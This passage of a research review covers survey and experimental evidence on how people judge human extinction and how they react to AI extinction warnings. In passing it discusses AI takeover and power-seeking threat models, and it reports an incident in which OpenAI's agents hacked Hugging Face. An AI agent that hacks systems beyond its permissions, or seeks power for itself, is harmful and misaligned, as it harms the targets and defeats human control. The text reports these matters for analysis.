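| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages cover only people who gave the expected ranking, which makes the students seem closer to Parfit's view than they were. A third of the students who read the basic version ranked the outcomes differently and so did not answer the second question. Counting them as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the students' figure from 37% to 24%. The same correction lowers the British figures proportionally less, from 23% to 19% for the basic version and from 77% to 67% for the very good future.

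The last column comes from only 71 people, recruited through effective altruism and existential risk groups. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for devoting oneself to preventing it. That is plausible, but people in these groups have often encountered Parfit's argument, so they may have adopted this view after joining.

### Why the answers changed

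Schubert and colleagues give two explanations for the basic result: people feel strongly for the victims, and they neglect the long-term consequences. They asked about zebras to weaken people's sympathy for individual victims. But people may be used to thinking of wild animals as species, since conservation campaigns usually ask them to save "the tiger" rather than a particular tiger.

Sterility is a better test of sympathy because the victims are still human. If everyone became sterile, humanity would die out without anyone being killed. This version doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, but the ten-point rise among Americans could have been due to chance. More than half of the British participants still saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% of people becoming sterile than between 80% and everyone, perhaps because being unable to have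 children is itself a serious harm.

Asking people to consider the long term roughly doubled the share in both countries. Some of this increase may have occurred because the instruction put "the long-term consequences" in bold, which hinted at what a thoughtful answer would consider. Even then, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans chose the first difference, so forgetting about the future can't be the whole explanation.

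Some people may not consider it a great loss if future people never exist. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. Someone can hold this view and still care about future generations, because they can want whoever is alive in 2200 to live well without thinking that anyone has to be alive then. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* reports that most people appear to value the welfare of future generations for its own sake.

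The very good future had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. Participants read that humanity would definitely recover, that its future would be very long, and that life would be better "in every conceivable way". Schubert and colleagues attribute the extra effect, compared with the long-term version, to how good the future was. Certainty about recovery could also explain some of it, since it raises *q* to 100%. A version with guaranteed full recovery to a world like today's would help separate the two.

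The 183 Americans expected the future, if humanity survived, to be only about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a fairly strong correlation of 0.51). So part of the disagreement between the public and philosophers such as Parfit may be about what the future will be like rather than how much it matters.

In both national samples, people who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful thought might lead more people to this view. That may be true, but they compared people with different scores and did not test whether thinking harder changes a person's answer.

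### Later studies of how much extinction matters

The same team found the main British result again in American and student samples, but independent replications appear to be lacking. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor, and it shares an author, Lucius Caviola, with the earlier work. It reports five studies from 2022 to 2024, four in the United States and one in China. These measured how bad people thought extinction would be but didn't compare it with a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

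Between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. When Americans rated possible reasons why it would be bad, they rated three as strongest: the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two go beyond the immediate deaths, so people recognise the loss of the future when they see it on a list, even if they don't give it much weight in Parfit's comparison.

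The priority people give to preventing extinction depends greatly on the question they are asked. In one sample of Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority", and the median respondent thought 11% of the world's income should go to it. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The rankings varied more for extinction than for any other issue, so a good number of people must have put it near the top.

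These participants didn't think extinction was a negligible risk. Their median estimate of its chance this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. But the median answer for how high the chance would have to be before preventing extinction became the highest priority was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. A 30% chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, without counting future generations.

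Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by making the much larger scale of extinction obvious. Before asking some participants about extinction, they asked how high the risk of everyone dying in a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants were no more willing than others to put preventing extinction ahead of issues such as healthcare and education.

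In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Most could do it correctly afterwards, but neither their thresholds nor their priorities changed. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% among people who had no training.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but the difference between their two experiments makes this seem doubtful. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untrained or unprompted groups averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, a gap much larger than the effect of either intervention. Both experiments used American participants from the same website, within about two months of each other. Participants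 in the first group had just imagined a risk that would kill everyone, which may have raised their answers.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) examined how 2,072 people divided resources between several risks. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is found by multiplying the chances of surviving each. If those chances are 50% for one risk and 90% for another, the overall chance is 45%. Adding ten percentage points to the first raises this to 54%, while adding ten to the second raises it only to 50%. Participants considered how much an investment would reduce each risk, but they put too little into the risks that humanity was less likely to survive. So people who want to prevent extinction may still neglect the most dangerous threats.

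Surveys also need to specify that extinction means nobody is left. Billet, who worked on a study of beliefs about the end of the world, told DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia. One study by Coleman and colleagues specified that "no human being will ever live anymore", but many polls about AI "ending humanity" let respondents decide what that means.

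Most of this research used online volunteers, who may not be typical of their countries. ORI's *The End of the World*, an American project that began in May 2025, plans nationally representative surveys and experiments on extinction and on lesser global catastrophes. Its description calls the existing literature "scanty".

### What this can explain about attention

Someone who counts only deaths would consider extinction 1.25 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. They should worry more about a 2% chance of the smaller catastrophe (128 million expected deaths) than about a 1% chance of extinction (80 million). Parfit would worry more about the extinction risk if humanity were likely to recover from the smaller catastrophe. Most people's moral judgements therefore give them little reason to pay special attention to the small chance that a danger could kill everyone. Given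 those judgements, a government could reasonably prepare only for ordinary pandemics.

This explanation differs from scope neglect, because a person who counts only deaths can fully understand the difference between 6.4 billion and 8 billion and still reject Parfit's conclusion. Like scope neglect, it can help explain why extinction gets no more attention than other enormous disasters, but not why it gets less than much smaller ones.

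Even so, the 183 Americans in the 2019 survey felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction, with an average rating of 6.01 out of 7. They also leaned towards thinking this work more important to fund than other areas of government. Eight billion deaths alone would justify a large effort, as the earlier example of a measure worth $80 billion showed without counting future people.

No one has tested whether this moral judgement affects attention. Neither of Coleman and colleagues' interventions emphasised the loss of the future, so their failure doesn't show that emphasising it would fail. Researchers could give people the long-term version of Parfit's comparison, then ask them to rank extinction against healthcare and education. If the share who find extinction uniquely bad doubles but the ranking stays the same, the moral judgement probably has little to do with the neglect.

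### Whether the field should follow the public

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the study of existential risk relies on values most people don't share. They made this argument in a 2021 paper and again in the 2024 chapter. They say the dominant approach, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", combines three beliefs: that the best outcome contains the most total well-being, that technologically enhanced successors to humans could have far more valuable lives, and that the far future should often take priority over the present.

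Cremer and Kemp's best example is Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, which counts a permanent failure to reach the highest level of technology as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this, which seems right.

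They have less direct evidence about what the public believes. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey shows what ordinary people think about extinction. For that, they cite Schubert and colleagues and note that how much the public's views overlap with the experts' depends heavily on how the question is framed.

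Cremer and Kemp accept the reply that an unpopular view can be true, but they object to relying on a single unpopular view while moral questions remain unsettled, especially when the people who hold it advise governments and receive hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. They want researchers to study how humanity could die out separately from how bad that would be, and to give the public more say over which risks to take.

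Another reply is that quick survey answers are a poor guide to what the public values. In a discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, a co-author of a related study of how people judge the value of future lives warns against basing policy on such answers, because most people have never thought about these questions, their answers are often inconsistent, and they tend to revise them after more careful reasoning. Schubert and colleagues likewise doubt that their basic result reflects people's considered views. But this also makes it hard to claim that the public would agree with Parfit if it thought longer. More deliberation, as Cremer and Kemp propose, would be a reasonable way to find out.

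*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) gives its author's personal view that future lives count, since there is no good reason to prefer a stranger alive today to one not yet born. But it also argues that policy on catastrophic risk should follow the majority view, which might differ.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism is much stronger against treating technological stagnation as a catastrophe than against efforts to prevent extinction, which most people support for their own reasons. It matters most when protecting living people conflicts with protecting possible future people, for example if someone proposed letting many living people die to save a much larger number in the future. The survey evidence gives no reason to think the public would agree to that.

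### Why longtermists now focus less on extinction

Even longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a major moral priority, may have become less focused on extinction. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a shift over the last few years towards dangers that humanity would survive, particularly a small group using AI to take extreme power. Hutchinson's evidence is mostly her own impression of the community. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to develop longtermism, replied with a survey of people at a February 2026 meeting on existential security. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, AI systems that seek power for themselves second, and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of those at the meeting.

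Hutchinson heard several reasons for the change. AI systems understand human intentions better than many people expected, which makes an AI with completely alien goals seem less likely. AI progress has been gradual enough for people to notice that controlling the technology would give them power, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. She also mentions the American government's opposition to AI safety laws.

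MacAskill's own, more fundamental reason is that he thinks the human species would probably survive if AI took power from humanity, and that AI systems would spread through space in almost every case. Since he expects there will nearly always be a future, the question for him is who will guide it. He gives a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation.

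In this argument, the death of every human would not necessarily be extinction "in the relevant sense", because AI systems or an intelligent species that evolved later could take humanity's place. Few members of the public would agree. The argument follows from valuing the long-term future above the survival of one species, and it supports Cremer and Kemp's claim that some of the field's priorities rest on unusual values.

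Others in the discussion disagreed about whether an AI takeover would cause extinction. One commenter thought it was the most likely result. MacAskill answered that an AI in power would need almost no resources to keep some humans alive, so even a slight motive would be enough. He put humanity's chance of surviving past 2100 after a takeover at perhaps 80% or more. His estimate is a judgement about systems that don't exist yet, and an 80% chance of survival would still leave a 20% chance of billions of deaths.

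Another commenter, Ben Millwood, questioned whether preventing extinction protects the long-term future if the danger stays high afterwards. If the risk were one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add only one. If the risk instead fell to one in a million per century after this one, removing this century's one-in-six risk would add about 167,000 centuries. Parfit's billion years are therefore at stake only if humanity can become much safer, a condition he leaves out of his comparison.

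Hutchinson is unsure how far the shift is justified. She still thinks it is very hard to influence the distant future predictably, and extinction is one of the few events whose effects would clearly last. She also suspects that some longtermists talk more about concentration of power because their new allies find it more plausible than extinction. If so, the public's lack of interest in extinction may be influencing the specialists, whereas most explanations for low attention assume that the specialists influence the public.

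This change moves attention away from extinction but not from existential risk, since a permanent dictatorship would also destroy most of humanity's prospects. People may have changed what they discuss more than what they fund. MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled work into AI safety as into preventing people from using AI to seize extreme power.

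## Whether warnings of extinction engage people more than warnings of lesser harms

Campaigners who fear extinction from AI can warn that it might kill everyone, or they can talk about jobs and children and hope that the resulting laws also reduce the risk of extinction. In the few tests that compare messages directly, extinction warnings have been the least effective call to action.

### Ranking 18 messages

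In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

Each person answered 15 questions in a format called best-worst choice, or maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times. In effect, a message's score rises when someone picks it as most compelling and falls when someone picks it as least. This avoids a common problem with rating scales, where many people rate everything highly.

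Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about jobs and children did well because people can connect them to their own lives. Inflation and the cost of living probably made the threat to jobs feel more immediate, and people of both parties care about children's safety. In focus groups, participants kept mentioning two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots, while extinction had no such examples. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten enormous numbers of deaths, yet warnings about them did better than warnings of extinction, so the scale of death can't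 be the only thing that put people off. Perhaps people find a weapon easier to picture or believe in than an AI that kills everyone.

Best-worst choice doesn't show how strong any message is. Everyone has to pick a best and a worst, so someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages could give the same answers as someone who would never sign anything. Extinction could therefore come last whether it would move many people or none. It could also come last on average but strongly motivate a minority, which may be all a campaign needs at first. The test also measured people's guesses about what would make them act, not whether they acted.

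Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to present a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

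Trippenbach and three co-authors work for organisations with an interest in campaigns or policy: the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Such organisations need to know which messages work, so they have a reason to test them honestly. But the paper also presents the test as validation of a strategy it recommends, so independent researchers should repeat it.

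Their focus groups give a reason to doubt even the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So people who find the message compelling can still respond by taking a course instead of calling a representative.

### Signatures, protests and votes

A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. The Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

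The researchers probably scaled the index so that the leading harm scored 100. If so, the figures show how the harms ranked but not how many people each would move, and extinction isn't necessarily a seventh as motivating as environmental damage. Extinction also came last in the American test, but jobs came first there and well behind in this index. The American test had no environmental theme, which may partly explain why jobs came first.

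More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. This shows that people will act on AI when someone gives them an easy way. The figure covers all participants together, so it doesn't show that those who read about extinction were less likely to sign. The lab's plan, published on the funding site Manifund, was to compare how different harms affected intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The share of participants who signed after reading about each harm would be much better evidence than the index.

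The post's account of other people's research is also not fully reliable. According to the post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the same survey as evidence that this concern held steady at around 60%.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also readier to act when a harm was arriving now and when it affected others they cared about. A planned data centre can easily anger its neighbours because they know who wants to build it and which officials can stop it. Before the summer of 2026, campaigners warning of extinction had no comparable event to cite. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, campaigners could point to a company and an incident, so extinction might score higher if the trial were repeated.

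*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that real campaigns show the same pattern. About 300 people attended a PauseAI protest in London in February 2026, the group's largest so far, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day. The residents also had a specific decision to oppose and a good chance of winning. A petition asking the same town to support a treaty on AI would be a fairer comparison.

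There is less evidence on how these warnings affect votes. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 Americans and tested whether an advert about AI and job losses would move them towards Democratic candidates. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology-policy think tank, objects that the script predicted, without a credible basis, that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. If the objection is right, the test measured the effect of an extreme claim, and a realistic warning about jobs might move voters much less. A fair comparison of warnings about job losses and extinction would need two adverts that were equally alarming and equally well supported.

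### Warnings that changed people's estimates

Messages about extinction can still change what people believe. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and took audience questions. The audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

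*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys. The medians make the change look larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and a median taken from the midpoints of those ranges could move only in jumps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one.

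People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers are the closest the study has to the general public, but they had still chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title.

The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The main analysis leaves out half of the roughly 180 people present, who may have been less impressed. Soares had a clear stake in the result, since he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin, the study's other co-author, had moderated the discussion. Neither measured whether anyone did anything afterwards. Agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority started at 93%,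 which left little room for it to rise, and ended at 96%.

An earlier study used news articles and videos instead of a live event. Ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people each read or watched one item about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Afterwards, about 40% also ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. Some of that 40% could be noise, because the researchers counted everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down. After a video about AI killing everyone, participants could also easily guess what answer the researchers expected.

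Very short messages also seem to raise concern. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 100 participants spent about three minutes with educational material. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But only 21% said they were "much more concerned", and people are poor judges of how much a text has just changed their minds.

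Experiments with a comparison group give a more cautious estimate. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 people from Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the news would differ between groups in subject but not in tone or politics.

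The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The effect is fairly small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, and people had read only five headlines. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, and the evidence for it was weaker.

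Even after reading these headlines, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so people who expect extinction later than that would have rated it as unlikely. More surprisingly, participants thought the impact of existential risks would be about the same as that of immediate ones. Someone who rates a serious social problem near the top of a ten-point scale can't rate extinction as vastly worse, which may partly explain this result. But it also fits the earlier evidence that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad.

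### From belief to action

A person who accepts a warning must still consider it urgent and find something worth doing. Jain's poll of American voters gives a rough idea of how little belief can affect priorities. Those who expected extinction from AI were only about two percentage points more likely than other voters to put AI among their top two issues. If the belief caused that entire difference, a campaign that persuaded another 10% of voters to expect extinction would increase the share who put AI in their top two by only about 0.2 percentage points, which could be too small a change to see in a poll.

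Experiments with real petitions also suggest that people's attitudes and actions can differ. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a chatbot tried to win participants' support for a petition. In the first study, it made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. But the size of its effect on their attitudes didn't predict the size of its effect on their actions. If the same is true of warnings about AI, a campaign that picks the message that raises the most concern may miss the one that prompts the most action.

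Nuclear disarmament was among the subjects of these petitions, so people can be moved to act on a danger that might end civilisation. But they were responding to a specific request, and researchers were paying them for their time. According to the paper, such engagement may be hard to achieve outside a paid survey.

The emotional tone of a message may matter for the same reason. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about existential and catastrophic risk from AI raised people's estimates of the danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. But a hopeful message raised support for regulation most, partly by making people think regulation would work. This suggests that some people who hear only how bad the danger is are left without a reason to think they can reduce it.

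An extinction message can therefore strengthen people's belief in the danger but leave them feeling less moved to act than other messages do. The Harvard event and the headlines tested belief, while the American and British comparisons tested whether people felt moved to act.

### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics think warnings of extinction draw concern away from the harms AI is already causing, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* presented a well-known version in June 2023. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

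Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had made a similar case a few weeks earlier, after Hinton's warning, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*. They argued that focusing on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people AI already harms, and they included data centres' use of energy and water among the present dangers.

Part of this disagreement is about whether extinction is a real possibility. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial's contrast between "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and "actual risks". Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone will reject that contrast, and won't regard attention to extinction as a distraction even if it takes attention from other problems. Experiments on public opinion can't settle whether extinction is a real possibility, but they can test whether people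 who hear about it become less concerned about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test this, comparing how the group that read existential headlines and the control group rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
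| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-values needed adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, they could expect three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

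Six of the seven changes go against the distraction hypothesis, although only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, fits the hypothesis. Its *p*-value of 0.051 is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 for the result to be ignored. The larger third experiment found a slight rise in the same measure, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale.

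The fall could also come from a change in how people use the rating scale, a milder explanation than distraction. After reading about human extinction, a person may rate the impact of a biased hiring program 7 instead of 8 only because they are now comparing it with something worse. They could still be just as keen to have it fixed.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about present harms. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because participants rated each harm on its own scale and could express concern about one without giving up concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank harms, to rate the importance of other social issues, and to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article doesn't include these results, which would be more direct evidence on whether concern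 about extinction crowds out concern about other problems.

### A limited supply of worry, or of attention

The distraction hypothesis resembles an older idea from the psychologist Elke Weber, the finite pool of worry. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the claim that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Some psychologists instead expect that worry about one problem can spread to others and make a person more anxious in general.

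COVID-19 was a natural experiment, because it was a new worry that arrived suddenly and almost everywhere. In early results for *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), Sisco and colleagues found that attention to climate change and terrorism fell as the pandemic grew, but worry about them did not. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, just after the country's first lockdown, and also found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished.

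The political scientist Oleg Smirnov studied posts on Twitter and reached a different conclusion, as TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns* describes. The study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), reports that tweets about climate change became less negative and contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. Smirnov took this as support for a finite pool of worry. But tweets show what people choose to talk about, and the most anxious users may have switched to the pandemic while remaining just as worried about the climate. Lockdowns also cut traffic and pollution, which gave people good news to post about the environment.

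Attention seems to be more limited than worry. This matters for the distraction hypothesis because Hoes and Gilardi mostly tested worry. People can still report concern about biased algorithms in surveys, but newspapers, legislators and funders may spend less time on the subject because they are busy with extinction. *Nature*'s complaint was largely about this loss of attention.

### Present harms after the warnings of 2023

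The months after the 2023 warnings offer a rough test. If extinction had dominated the debate, governments would probably have neglected present harms, and groups working on those harms would probably have lost support. An analysis from late 2023 found few such effects in policy, searches, social media or funding.

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference. The British summit at Bletchley Park fits the hypothesis better, since three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers' reason was that existing national and international processes could deal with present harms.

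Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work focused on present harms.

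Well-known critics of present harms gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the warnings than before. Google searches for most of their organisations held steady or rose. The analysis used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with about 0.3 standard deviations more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and about 0.3 fewer for copyright.

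Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT, so this evidence cannot rule out that present harms would have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. The statistical model is meant to allow for this, but it relies on assumptions that the analyst admits are inaccurate. The analyst also worked in AI governance, closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the sums awarded in August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the warnings.

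The record rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which talk of extinction quickly deprives other work of money and political interest. A smaller or slower effect remains possible. Since both subjects involve AI, a warning about one may also draw attention to the other, and away from problems unrelated to AI.

### Beginning with present harms

Campaigners may be able to use both kinds of message together. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups, held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI. The most compelling case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the agents that hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. It worked with men and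 women in both political groups.

The sequence makes sense because each step makes the next one easier to believe. But focus groups are usually small, and dial ratings are an even weaker measure of engagement than a stated intention to sign a petition. An experiment could show whether the order matters by giving people the same material in different orders and then offering them a real petition to sign.

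People who respond to present harms may also want different laws. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued in 2023 that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues take a similar view, hoping that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also apply to far more dangerous systems. They admit that it might instead lead only to age limits on chatbots. Opposition to data centres has a similar limit, since a county that blocks one may only move it to the next county, where the developer can train the same model.

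One of PauseAI's organisers estimates, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, that about half the people who join the group are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. The group accepts them but tries to keep its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. This may be sensible, as long as members who joined for other reasons are willing to campaign for laws aimed at a danger they care less about.
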